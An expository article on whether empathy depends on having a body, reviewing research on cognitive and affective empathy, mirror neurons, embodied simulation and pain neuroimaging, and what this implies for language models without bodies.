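# Does empathy depend on having a body, and what follows for AI without one

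## What do "empathy" and "having a body" mean in this question?

Empathy is a general term for the ways one person registers and responds to what another is going through. One family of theories in psychology and neuroscience gives the body a central part in empathy. These theories propose that people understand others by reusing the motor, sensory and emotional processes that produce their own actions and feelings, which is called embodied simulation. The theories concern humans and other animals, but people now also apply them to AI, because large language models, which learn from text and produce it, answer medical questions and keep people company without having a body.

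In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that such systems need some model of internal bodily states to reach human-level understanding and behave well towards people. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) think that for many purposes a system can predict what someone feels, and respond suitably, without copying the human mechanism. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "empathy" can refer to several abilities and "having a body" to several conditions.

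### The components of empathy

In *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Daniel Batson listed eight phenomena that researchers call empathy, including knowing another person's internal state, matching their posture, coming to feel as they feel, and feeling distress at seeing them suffer. Most current work uses three components, which *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* (Lanfranchi, Dervy and Angeard, 2026) defines in the usual way. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily feeling it. Affect sharing, which many papers call affective empathy, is coming to feel something like what another person feels because they feel it. Empathic concern is caring about another person's welfare and wanting to help, whether or not one shares the feeling.

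A nurse is changing the dressing on a patient's burnt arm. She notices that he has stopped talking and is gripping the bed rail, remembers that his last dose of morphine was four hours ago, and correctly concludes that he is in severe pain and dreads the next strip of gauze. She has done this six times today, feels little, and mainly wants to finish, so her empathy for him is only cognitive.

On her first day on the ward, the same nurse might have flinched at his cry and felt her stomach turn before she had any idea what was wrong. This is affect sharing, and if the feeling is bad enough, she may leave the room instead of helping him. Now suppose that he is sedated and his face is slack. She cannot tell what he feels, if anything, and does not share his feelings, yet she wants him to recover and takes great care with the dressing. This is empathic concern, though not quite a pure example,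 because she must at least believe that things can go well or badly for him.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Cognitive empathy is the use of that ability to understand a particular person's state, which in most empathy research is a feeling. Tests of theory of mind often concern beliefs instead. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person being tested is asked where Sally will look for it. Schaich Borg and Read point out that a person can answer correctly without knowing anything about what Sally feels, and that someone can name the emotion in a photographed face without knowing anything about what the person pictured believes. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at the other.

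Affect sharing and theory of mind are less closely related. *Individual differences in emotion regulation* (2018) cites an experiment in which Kanske and colleagues measured both at once and found them independent in behaviour and in the brain. It also cites a model by Bird and Viding in which theory of mind may contribute to affect sharing but is not necessary for it.

Empathic concern also differs from the distress that drives a nurse out of the room. Batson tested this with people who watched someone receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. He made it easy for some of them to leave. If people help only to end their own discomfort, those who can easily leave should do so, but participants in whom he had encouraged concern still tended to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy calls the evidence impressive but notes the objection that Batson's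 experiments rule out only particular selfish explanations.

Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, polled a panel of specialists, and 85% of those who responded favoured replacing "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", the attribution of mental states to oneself and others. The panel reserved "empathy" for experiencing another's affective state while distinguishing it from one's own, a definition that 82.5% accepted. This requires self–other distinction, which is keeping track of whether a feeling is one's own or someone else's. A nurse who feels sick because of a patient's distress, but thinks her lunch is the cause, does not meet that condition. A machine that predicted feelings perfectly but felt nothing would have no empathy on the panel's definition, though it would have one of the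 three components on the three-component scheme. No experiment could decide between those descriptions, so it is safer to ask about each component by name.

### How researchers measure them

The most prominent questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. It has four scales of seven statements each, and respondents rate every statement from 0 ("does not describe me well") to 4 ("describes me very well"). *Heartfelt empathy?* (Ainley, Maister and Tsakiris, 2015) gives typical items. The empathic concern scale includes "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me". The perspective-taking scale covers trying to look at both sides of a question, the personal distress scale covers going to pieces in an emergency, and the fantasy scale covers involvement with characters in novels. None of the four measures affect sharing, so researchers who want to measure it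 need another questionnaire, such as the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy, which includes items like "People I am with have a strong influence on my mood". All these questionnaires record what people believe about themselves, or would like others to believe about them.

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test uses a task instead of self-description. Participants see 36 black-and-white photographs of the eye region and choose, for each, which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. More than 1,500 studies have used it. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test's creators settled on the correct answers. They took the photographs from magazines and supplied the words themselves. They then tried 40 items on 225 people and kept those on which at least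 half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one wrong word. Nobody knew what the people in the photographs had felt, so a high score means agreement with a British sample of the time. In one Chinese study, more than 60% of participants chose a "wrong" answer to one item, and the researchers recoded it as right.

Higgins and colleagues also analysed nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people and found that the scores did not behave like a measure of either one ability or separate abilities for positive, negative and neutral expressions. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) notes that scores also rise with vocabulary. This complicates any comparison with a system whose strength is language.

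One measure of cognitive empathy is the gap between a patient's rating of his own pain, on a scale from 0 to 10, and an observer's estimate of it. Something similar is routine in burn care. For *Person-Centred Pain Measurement in the ICU* (2024), pairs of nurses independently rated the pain of wound care directly after it ended. *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department* (2011) compared ratings from 36 nurses and 100 patients. The correlation was 0.53, so the nurses had a moderate sense of who was worse off, but their average rating was 6.77, about a point and a half below the patients' 8.24. A patient's facial expression can also affect the estimate. In a Korean study, *Differences in nurses' perceptions of self-reported pain and the administered morphine dose* (2020), two patients both reported pain of 8, but nurses judged it to be 7.11 when the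 patient grimaced and 5.86 when the patient smiled.

A rating of the patient's pain doesn't measure what the nurse feels, so a researcher has to ask about that separately. Lanfranchi and colleagues asked participants aged 3 to 20 about both a character's feelings and their own. In the task, a character who prefers, for example, green beans to chocolate picks a box blindfolded and then looks inside, and the participant judges whether the character is happy. The character's face is sometimes visible and sometimes covered by a question mark, in which case the participant has to reason from the preference and the outcome. Participants then report their own feeling, and a match with the character's counts as emotional contagion. The task does not measure empathic concern, and a child who knows the polite answer could report a matching feeling without feeling anything.

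### The senses of "having a body"

Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is the monitoring and regulation of the system's own states. A finer division helps with the evidence on humans.

A body can mean limbs and the ability to move them. It can mean sensation, which includes touch, warmth and pain from the skin as well as interoception, the sensing of internal conditions such as heartbeat, breathing and hunger. It can also mean having internal states to regulate. Living things must keep temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits or die, and this regulation is called homeostasis. Kadambi and colleagues strongly emphasize homeostasis and deny that interoception is just one more channel of data, because survival depends on a variable like blood sugar, whereas what the eyes take in can vary widely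 without harm. A robot with a thermometer senses heat, but it has no such stake in its temperature unless overheating is bad for it.

The remaining sense is the brain's representation of a body. In *The Bodily Formats Approach to Embodied Cognition*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman separates theories that explain cognition by the body itself from theories that explain it by representations of the body. He adds that thinking about a body is not enough to make a thought embodied. The nurse's thought that the patient's arm is burnt is about a body, but so is a line in the patient's medical record. Goldman is interested in whether the brain is using the formats it ordinarily uses to move, feel and monitor its own body.

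In real cases, some of these conditions can be met without the others. A paralysed person may be unable to move but still have a heartbeat to sense and a temperature to maintain. Some amputees still feel the missing limb, so the representation of a body part can outlast the part itself. A language model that steers a robot arm gains movement but has nothing to regulate. A disembodied AI, meaning a system with no physical body and no internal states that it must regulate to keep existing, lacks movement, sensation and regulation. Whether it lacks representation is less clear, because a model trained on human writing contains a great deal of information about bodies, though it did not get that information by controlling one.

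### Three ways empathy might depend on a body

"Empathy depends on having a body" can be a claim about what empathy is (the constitution claim), how someone acquires it (the acquisition claim), or what happens each time someone empathises (the use claim).

A simple argument for the constitution claim concerns affect sharing. Sharing a feeling means having one, and a feeling is at least partly an awareness of the state of one's body, so nothing without a body can share a feeling. This reasoning depends mainly on the second premise, which many philosophers would dispute. The argument does not apply to cognitive empathy, because someone can judge that a burn hurts without feeling pain.

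The best-known support for the acquisition claim is a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary, a neuroscientist, has grown up in a black-and-white room, and it seems that she cannot know what seeing red is like, whatever else she has learned. By the same reasoning, a nurse who had never been in pain could know that a patient was suffering without grasping what that is like for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the replies: understanding comes in degrees, people can approximate an unfamiliar experience from simpler ones of their own, and they can learn from testimony, which is why archives record survivors' accounts of atrocities.

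The use claim is that bodily processes contribute to empathy every time it occurs. This might be true only of humans. Schaich Borg and Read accept that mirroring, in which observing another's state activates a similar state in the observer, is probably an important mechanism of some human empathy, but they see no obvious reason to require it of a machine.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Evidence that leaves it standing |
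|---|---|---|
| Constitution: a body is part of what empathy is | A clear case of empathy to which nothing bodily contributes | Accurate prediction of feelings, if the claim concerns sharing them |
| Acquisition: learning to empathise requires a body | Normal empathy in someone who never had the bodily capacity | Normal empathy in someone who had the capacity and lost it |
| Use: bodily processes do some of the work each time | Unchanged empathy when those processes are blocked or destroyed | A different kind of system that manages without them, if the claim concerns humans |

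With three components of empathy and four senses of "body", there are thirty-six versions of the three claims. Nobody defends many of these, such as the claim that having legs is part of what concern is.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, consider the related question of whether understanding a word requires the sensory and motor systems. They set out three possibilities. The bodily process may be necessary for the ability, it may contribute without being necessary, or it may play no role.

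Correlation is not enough to decide among them. Scans reliably show that when people read "kick", brain areas that control the leg become active. But Goldman reports an objection from Mahon and Caramazza, two critics of embodied theories, that the reader may understand the word first, and activity may then spread to the motor system as a by-product. Similarly, even if scans showed the nurse's own pain-related areas responding while she watched the dressing, she might have worked out that he was in pain by other means and winced afterwards.

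Interference is a stronger test, in which the experimenter disrupts the process and looks for a drop in performance. In one experiment that Ostarek and Bottini describe, 205 people judged whether words named living things while also doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The more visual experience a word's meaning involved, the more the shapes interfered, which is good evidence that visual processes contribute. But magnetic pulses to the motor cortex have slowed people's responses to action words in some studies, sped them up in others, and done neither in at least one. A pulse can also affect regions connected to the one the experimenter targeted.

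Deficits are interference with the body that occurs naturally or by accident. When someone loses a bodily capacity and an ability along with it, the two may be linked, or the damage may have affected each separately. Many studies found that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, also had trouble with action words, but a later study with more tightly controlled wording found no such deficit. If the ability survives, the person may have found another way to do the task. This is most likely in people who have lacked the capacity from birth, since they have had a lifetime to compensate.

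A single person who has normal ability but lacks the supposed requirement can refute a claim of strict necessity. Ostarek and Bottini's main example is colour, because only sight gives direct experience of it. Some people blind from birth judge the similarities among colours so much like sighted people that their answers reproduce the familiar colour wheel. They might be substituting another sense, like the blind man in John Locke who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. Brain imaging makes that less likely, because colour similarity showed up in visual cortex in sighted people but in language-related areas of the temporal lobe in blind people. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that sensory simulation is not strictly necessary for conceptual knowledge, but based on the interference experiments, they think it contributes when people have it.

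Such a case is persuasive only if the capacity is absent and the ability is normal. Someone can answer that grass is green just because the two words often appear together, so a fair test has to rule out that shortcut. This condition applies even more strictly to a language model that correctly estimates a burn patient's pain. If the model passes a test that word associations cannot solve, it makes the estimate without using a body. Even then, a weaker form of the acquisition claim could hold, because the people who wrote the model's training text had bodies, and some of them had been burnt.

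## How could a body help someone understand another person?

Suppose a woman watches her husband sniff a carton of milk and wrinkle his nose. According to the theory of embodied simulation, seeing his face activates the brain processes that produce her own disgust, and perhaps those that would wrinkle her own nose. This puts her into a faint version of the state sour milk would cause in her. She attributes that state to him, and so understands that the milk disgusts him. Most of this can happen automatically and outside her awareness.

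In *What is so special about embodied simulation?*, Gallese and Sinigaglia (2011) specify that the states or processes people reuse to understand others are "represented with a bodily format". Vittorio Gallese, a neuroscientist who helped discover mirror neurons, thinks this kind of understanding often requires no further reasoning. Gallese and Cuccio argue in *The Paradigmatic Body* that the motor system represents goals such as grasping as well as muscle contractions. On this view, when someone reaches for a cup, an observer's motor system can register the purpose of the reach without explicit thought about the person's intentions.

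Alvin Goldman's version has more steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains that the wife first experiences simulated disgust, then introspects and classifies it as disgust, and finally judges that her husband is disgusted. Goldman counts only the judgement as understanding him and treats the simulation as one of its causes, whereas Gallese holds that the simulation can itself be the understanding. Critics of Gallese's view object that feeling disgust is not the same as representing someone else as disgusted, since the wife might simply feel sick. Its defenders reply that not all understanding is a judgement.

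Some simulation has little to do with the body. A chess player who imagines what she would do in her opponent's position uses her own decision-making to predict his, but she doesn't need her muscles or stomach for it. Goldman therefore separates this kind of deliberate imagination from automatic mirroring, and the case that the body helps us understand others depends mainly on mirroring.

### Mirror neurons

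In the late 1980s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma recorded from single neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques, a region that prepares movements. Some of these neurons fired when a monkey grasped an object with either hand, which suggested that they encoded the goal rather than a particular movement. To the team's surprise, some of the same neurons also fired between trials, when the monkey sat still and saw an experimenter grasp and place objects for the next trial. Further experiments confirmed the finding, and these cells became known as mirror neurons.

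Mirror neurons match seen actions to performed ones less closely than their name suggests. *Action mirroring and action understanding* (Csibra, 2007) reports that only 19% to 41% of them respond to seeing an action performed in the same way as the one they help produce. Most match more loosely. For example, a neuron that is active when a monkey grasps with its hand may also respond when the monkey sees someone grasp with the mouth.

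When a macaque watches an action, its brain partly recreates the activity involved in performing it. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, recorded 433 premotor neurons while macaques either grasped objects or watched an experimenter do so. Of these, 285 were active in both conditions. There were enough trials to analyse 240 of those, and only 67 responded to the four types of grip in a consistent order across the two conditions. Activity across the whole population also matched only in part, as ten patterns that accounted for 67.2% of the variation during watching accounted for 26.7% during grasping.

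Researchers can rarely place electrodes inside human brains, so most human evidence for mirror neurons comes from brain scans or electrodes on the scalp. These methods show that a region is active both when a person acts and when they watch someone else act, but not that the same cells are. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports that the existence of human mirror neurons remained controversial until researchers observed them directly in surgical patients.

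Such evidence extends beyond movement to disgust and touch. In an experiment by Wicker and colleagues, participants watched films of disgusted faces and then inhaled foul smells, and both activated the left anterior insula. *Somatosensation in social perception* (Keysers, Kaas and Gazzola, 2010) describes a similar overlap for touch. Participants' secondary somatosensory cortex, a later stage of touch processing, responded both when an experimenter touched their legs and when they saw someone else's legs being touched. Some earlier stages responded only to touch on the participant's own body, which could explain why observers seldom confuse seeing touch with being touched. About 1% of people, however, feel touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched.

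### Rival explanations

The main philosophical rival to simulation theory is theory-theory, the view that people understand others by applying largely unconscious general knowledge about minds. One principle might be that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. The wife might infer her husband's disgust from what she knows about sour milk and wrinkled noses. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two approaches to ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or build a model and test it, as an observer does in simulation by using their own mind as the model.

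Each approach handles some cases better. If a friend wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant sells it, one can imagine having the same desire and belief and see what decision follows. But the philosopher Jane Heal points out that if the friend has taken an unfamiliar drug, imagination doesn't help, and one needs information about the drug's effects. However, people often assume that others know what they themselves know, an error that makes sense if they are using their own minds as models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consensus that people use both methods, but no agreement on how much each contributes.

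A simpler alternative is that people recognise actions and expressions visually. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) describe the visual system as breaking an action into postures and movements and comparing them with stored descriptions of familiar actions. A match then gives the observer access to knowledge about the action, including its usual purpose. They think covert imitation can help when the view is poor, for instance by keeping a fleeting movement in memory for longer. Visual matching explains how someone recognises a grimace, but working out why the other person is grimacing may still take general knowledge or imagination.

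The philosopher Shaun Gallagher rejects an assumption shared by theory-theory and simulation, that other minds are hidden and observers must reach them by some internal process. In *Understanding Others* (2008), he gives embodied interaction a central, though not exclusive, role. On this phenomenological view, the wife sees the disgust in her husband's face and in the way he pushes the carton towards her, and understands it partly by responding to him. The body matters because people use it to interact, whether or not one brain copies another's state. In a later paper, *Reuse and body-formatted representations in simulation theory*, Gallagher objects that representations of the body inside a brain are not truly embodied and leave out interaction. But saying that people see disgust directly does not explain how the brain makes this possible, and mirroring could be part of the answer.

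### Does recognition come before the motor response?

Like Mahon and Caramazza on action words, Csibra thinks the motor response may follow understanding instead of producing it. He proposes that processes outside the motor system first interpret the action. The motor system then reconstructs a movement that would achieve the goal, which helps the observer predict what will happen next. He is arguing against the direct-matching hypothesis, which holds that seeing a movement triggers the corresponding motor programme and that the observer learns the goal from that.

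Several monkey experiments fit his proposal. In one, monkeys saw the same hand movement each time as a hand reached behind a screen. Their mirror neurons fired if they knew an object was there, but not if they knew there was none. In another, some neurons responded differently to a grasp depending on whether the experimenter was going to eat the food or put it in a container. In a third, monkeys spent two months watching people pick up food with sticks. Neurons that were active when the monkeys grasped food by hand began to respond to the sight of the stick, though the monkeys had never learned to use one. Information about the goal seems to have reached the motor system from elsewhere.

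People can also attribute goals to things that they could not imitate. Csibra and his colleagues showed 12-month-old infants an animation of a circle that repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach another circle. They then removed the obstacle. The infants' looking times suggested that they now expected the circle to go straight across and found another jump surprising. Csibra describes such reasoning with Bayes' rule:

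p(goal | action) = p(action | goal) × p(goal) / p(action)

The left side is the probability that someone has a certain goal, given what they did. To calculate it, an observer needs p(action | goal), the probability that a person with that goal would act that way. The observer could estimate this from past experience, by asking how efficiently the action achieves the goal, or by feeding the goal into her own motor system to see what movement results. So simulation can contribute even on Csibra's account, but it is only one way to estimate one term.

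Simulationists reply that we should expect sensitivity to goals if the motor system itself represents them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the motor system gets information about an object behind a screen. They have a better reply to another of Csibra's points, which relied on early reports that mirror neurons do not respond to mimed grasps. Chatzimichail and colleagues note that later studies found that most mirror neurons do respond to movements without an object, though more weakly. In their own recordings, activity also followed the detailed movements of the hand. While the monkeys watched, it revealed the type of grip only once the experimenter had begun to move.

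*Continuous Theta-Burst Stimulation Demonstrates a Causal Role of Premotor Homunculus* reports an experiment in which researchers used magnetic stimulation to interfere with the hand area or the lip area of participants' left premotor cortex, in separate sessions, and then asked them to recognise mimed actions. Participants were worse at recognising hand actions after stimulation of the hand area, and worse at recognising mouth actions after stimulation of the lip area. Neither a general loss of concentration nor a motor response that merely followed recognition would produce this pattern.

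The result doesn't show that recognition requires the motor system. As in the action-word studies, the stimulation may have affected connected areas. The motor system could also influence recognition without being necessary for it, just as seeing a speaker's lips affects what people hear, although they can understand speech without it (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*). Over three years, the motor and premotor cortex of a patient known as J.R. deteriorated, along with other brain areas. J.R. had increasing difficulty performing actions but recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. The evidence suggests that motor processes contribute to recognition in some conditions but are not necessary for it.

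Goldman thinks emotions provide better evidence than actions. People with Huntington's disease, which can damage the brain's disgust system, have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, even when their general knowledge about disgust is intact. But they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, makes a similar point about fear. SM, a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides, had difficulty recognising fearful faces, but not when researchers told her to look at the eyes. Saxe accepts that observers often enter a state that matches another person's, but finds no evidence that they use it to work out what the other person is feeling.

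She sees even less evidence of simulation in how people attribute beliefs to others. In one test, a neighbour sees someone hide a passport in a pizza box. After the neighbour leaves, the person replaces the passport with scissors. A patient with damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, often answered that the neighbour would expect to find pizza, even though the patient knew what was really in the box. The damage had impaired the patient's ability to attribute beliefs but not the ability to have them. The result is no evidence that the patient simulated the neighbour's beliefs before judging them, though Goldman could say that the damage affected only that final stage of judgement.

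### Does embodied simulation rule out other physical bases?

Multiple realizability is the view that one mental process can run on different physical bases. For example, a brain and a computer can both work out the grammar of a sentence. In *The Paradigmatic Body*, Gallese and Cuccio argue that embodied simulation counts against this view, because human cognition necessarily depends on the kind of body humans have. They doubt that anyone could explain the sense of elevation people feel in a Gothic cathedral in terms of algorithms, without referring to muscular, tactile and visceral experience.

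Even if every human used the motor system to understand every action, some other process might also work, just as a quartz watch keeps time without the gravity a pendulum clock needs. Gallese and Cuccio would need to show that there is no alternative process, and the finding that infants attributed a goal to a circle suggests that humans already have one. Mirroring also seems to have more than one possible physical basis. Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* that researchers have found it in birds and rodents, whose bodies and brains are quite unlike a monkey's.

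The argument also depends on what counts as simulation. The philosopher Susan Hurley defined it as the reuse of a mechanism, to distinguish it from reasoning that reaches the same result. By that definition, a computer that correctly inferred a person's disgust from general knowledge would not be simulating, but it might still understand what the person felt.

Goldman's version needs even less of a body. The Philosophers' Magazine reports Shapiro's objection that Goldman's bodily representations could exist in a brain kept alive in a vat. Goldman answers that the content of these representations probably depends on what they causally interact with, so a brain in a vat would not have the same thoughts as an ordinary one. If so, the body helps determine what a representation is about, though this doesn't show that the body must be biological.

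Gallese and Cuccio's conclusion is more plausible for affect sharing if feelings are partly an awareness of one's own body. Mirror neurons provide little evidence that they are.

### Predictions that separate the theories

| Situation | If embodied simulation is necessary | If knowledge or visual recognition is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Something disrupts the observer's own motor or emotional processes | Recognition of the matching action or feeling gets worse | Recognition stays normal, at least when the view is clear |
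| The observer has never been able to make the movement | Recognition is slower or less accurate | Recognition is normal if the movement is familiar by sight |
| The other person reacts differently from the observer | Errors lean towards what the observer would feel | Errors depend on what the observer doesn't know |
| The observer has no body but plenty of information about people | Understanding fails | Understanding can succeed |

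If Gallagher is right, people should also understand someone better when they can interact than when they watch a recording of the same behaviour.

Saxe proposes a test of whether mirror neurons register intentions or only physical actions. A monkey and a person both see an apple on a table. Something then blocks the person's view, and the monkey sees an experimenter take the apple away. The person then reaches for the apple. A human observer would know that she intends to grasp an apple, even though her hand is moving towards an empty table. If mirror neurons represent her intention, they should fire as they would for a real grasp, but Saxe predicts that they would not.

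## Does seeing pain use the same brain processes as feeling it?

Pain has become an important test case for embodied simulation, partly because researchers can control how much of it people feel. They can give a volunteer a shock of known strength, have her watch someone else receive the same shock, and compare the two brain responses. Vicarious pain is a response, in the brain or in conscious feeling, to seeing or knowing that someone else is in pain. If people understand others' pain by simulating it, vicarious pain should use the processes that produce their own pain.

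### Shared regions and bodily reactions

In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Singer, Seymour and colleagues scanned women's brains while either the women or their partners, who sat beside the scanner, received shocks to the right hand. Sixteen couples took part, according to HealthDay. The anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex became active both when a woman received a painful shock and when a signal indicated that her partner was receiving one. The response was stronger in women with higher empathy scores. Regions that process bodily sensation, including the somatosensory cortex and the posterior insula, responded only to the woman's own pain. The researchers concluded that empathy involves the part of the pain network that makes pain unpleasant, but not the part that registers its sensory qualities.

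*Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Highlights the Sensorimotor Side of Empathy for Pain* (Avenanti, Bueti and colleagues, 2005) reports a response that depended on where the pain was. A magnetic pulse to the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch, and the size of the electrical signal in the muscle indicates how ready the motor system is to move it. The researchers measured this signal in people's hands while they watched needles enter a hand, a foot or an object. The signal shrank only in the observer's muscle that corresponded to the one the needle entered. The reduction was related to how observers rated the sensory qualities of the other person's pain, but not to measures of emotional empathy.

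The methods may explain why the two teams reached different conclusions. The women in the scanner learned of the pain from a signal, whereas Avenanti's participants saw the needle go in. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) reports that sensory and motor areas respond much more consistently to visible injuries than to symbols.

However, a motor reaction to seeing a needle need not copy the other person's pain. In a related experiment, *Freezing or escaping*, seeing pain in someone's hand inhibited the observer's corresponding hand and made the opposite hand more excitable, as though the observer were preparing to freeze or pull away. Riečanský and Lamm add that the spinal reflex that pulls a limb away from harm gets stronger when people see others in pain, but also when they see unpleasant pictures unrelated to pain. They attribute these reactions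 to a system that defends the body, though they think it also helps bring the observer's state closer to the sufferer's.

### From regions to patterns

As with human mirror neurons, overlap in a scan doesn't show that the same cells are active, because each voxel, the small cube that a scan measures, contains thousands of neurons. The regions that Singer and colleagues identified also respond to many other things. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* that across more than 3,500 imaging studies, these regions were among the most often active in tasks of every kind. Only a small minority of neurons in the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex are related to pain, and a stimulus that would hurt most people can activate this region even in people who have never felt pain. The woman's response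 there to her partner's shock could simply mean that the shock upset her or caught her attention.

Multivariate pattern analysis looks for differences that an average conceals. Suppose a region has only two voxels. When a woman feels mild pain, their activity levels are 3 and 1, and when she feels strong pain, they are 5 and 1. When she sees someone else in mild pain, the levels are 1 and 3, and for strong pain they are 1 and 5. The region's average rises from 2 to 3 in both cases, so an analysis of averages would find an overlap. But the first voxel's activity rises only with her own pain, and the second's rises only with the other person's.

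Real patterns involve many thousands of voxels. An algorithm gives each voxel a weight, *w*, and multiplies it by that voxel's activity, *x*. It then adds up the results to produce a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The algorithm finds the weights that best predict people's pain ratings, and researchers test those weights on someone whose data the algorithm has not used. They can then apply the weights for felt pain to scans of people watching someone else in pain. If the same pattern represents felt and observed pain, the score should rise with the severity of the other person's injury.

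Krishnan and colleagues did this with 28 people. In one session, participants received painful heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot. On another day, they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, imagined each injury happening to them, and rated how much it would hurt. The researchers used an existing pattern, the Neurologic Pain Signature, for felt pain and trained a new one for observed pain. The table gives the percentage of participants in whom each pattern correctly identified the more intense condition, where guessing would give 50%.

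| Pattern | Strong or weak felt pain | Strong or weak observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% differed reliably from chance. The felt-pain pattern mainly involved the insula, the cingulate cortex and secondary somatosensory cortex. The observed-pain pattern involved regions that people use to think about other minds, including the temporo-parietal junction. Damage to that area left Saxe's patient unable to work out what a neighbour believed. Even within the parts of the insula and cingulate cortex that responded to both kinds of pain, a pattern trained on one kind could not predict the other.

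The scans also showed whether the pain was in an upper or lower limb, with 93% accuracy for both felt and observed pain. This information came from the brain's usual maps of the body when the pain was felt, but from other areas, including the medial prefrontal cortex, when it was observed. This suggests that people can represent where someone else is hurt without reusing the map of their own sensations.

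Two smaller tests gave similar results. In a group of 28 people, the felt-pain pattern distinguished stronger from weaker pressure on a thumbnail 71% of the time, so it was not limited to heat. A third group of 15 received shocks to the ankle and saw pictures of other people's pain, this time without being told to imagine themselves in the picture. The felt-pain pattern responded more to the shocks than to the pictures in all 15, and the observed-pain pattern responded more to the pictures in 73% of them.

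This is good evidence that seeing an injury does not produce a weaker version of the brain state that the injury would cause. Its implications for empathy are less clear. Participants in the main experiment rated how much an injury would hurt *them*, so the second pattern may track imagining one's own pain. Krishnan and colleagues chose these instructions because earlier studies suggested that they increase the overlap, which makes the lack of overlap more striking. But the felt-pain pattern distinguishes pain from other bad experiences, such as remembered pain and social rejection, so it would probably miss any unpleasantness that pain shares with them.

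Other teams have found patterns of brain activity common to felt and observed pain, but those patterns also appeared in response to things like disgust and unfairness. People who see someone in pain may therefore share a general bad feeling rather than pain specifically. Whether this counts as affect sharing depends on how closely the two people's feelings have to match.

### People who feel the pain they see

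An average across participants can also hide differences between them. Up to a quarter of people consciously feel pain when they see someone else in pain, according to *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers call these people vicarious pain responders and suspected that felt and observed pain would have more in common in their brains than in other people's.

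Researchers screened about 500 students by showing them 16 videos of injections and minor sports injuries and asking whether they felt pain in their own bodies. Of the 65 students they then recruited, 25 felt no pain, 20 felt it in a particular part of the body, and 20 felt a more general, emotional kind of pain.

In a session before the scan, each participant sat beside an experimenter, and both wore electrodes. An arrow showed who would receive the next shock, and one, two or three lightning bolts showed its strength. The experimenter received no shocks but reacted as if she did. Non-responders tended to rate their own pain as worse than hers at the same shock level, whereas responders rated the two more equally. People who shared more of the experimenter's pain also thought she was in more pain, so affect sharing and cognitive empathy were not fully independent here.

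Ordinary analyses of the brain scans found no differences between the groups in the strength of activity. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier, an algorithm that sorts brain patterns into categories, to distinguish trials in which the participant received the shock from trials in which the experimenter did. It used activity in the insula, the mid-cingulate cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which respond to pain. The classifier performed better than chance in every group, but it was less accurate for responders. Li and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as a sign of a weaker boundary between self and other.

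The result has other possible explanations. In some trials nobody received a painful shock, so the result may reflect whose turn it was as much as whose pain it was. Responders also said they had thought more about the experimenter during her trials, and this difference in attention might make the two kinds of trial look more alike.

Li and colleagues also found some evidence of shared patterns. A classifier trained on participants' own pain could identify the experimenter's pain above chance in the mid-cingulate cortex and right insula, which Krishnan and colleagues had not found. A classifier trained on the experimenter's pain and tested on participants' own pain worked better for responders in the left somatosensory cortex. But this was the only one of eight regions to show a group difference, and the result (p = 0.028) would not be significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons.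 A classifier trained and tested on the experimenter's pain did no better than chance in any region, so the signal for the experimenter's pain was weak to begin with.

The same participants also looked at pictures of hands and feet in a separate task. Li and colleagues report that a whole-brain marker of physical pain distinguished painful from harmless pictures better in responders than in non-responders. Shared processing may therefore be stronger in a minority of people, though both results come from one sample. Non-responders felt almost nothing when the experimenter received a shock but still rated her pain. Those ratings are a weak test of cognitive empathy, because the lightning bolts largely showed participants what to answer.

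### Changing the observer's own pain

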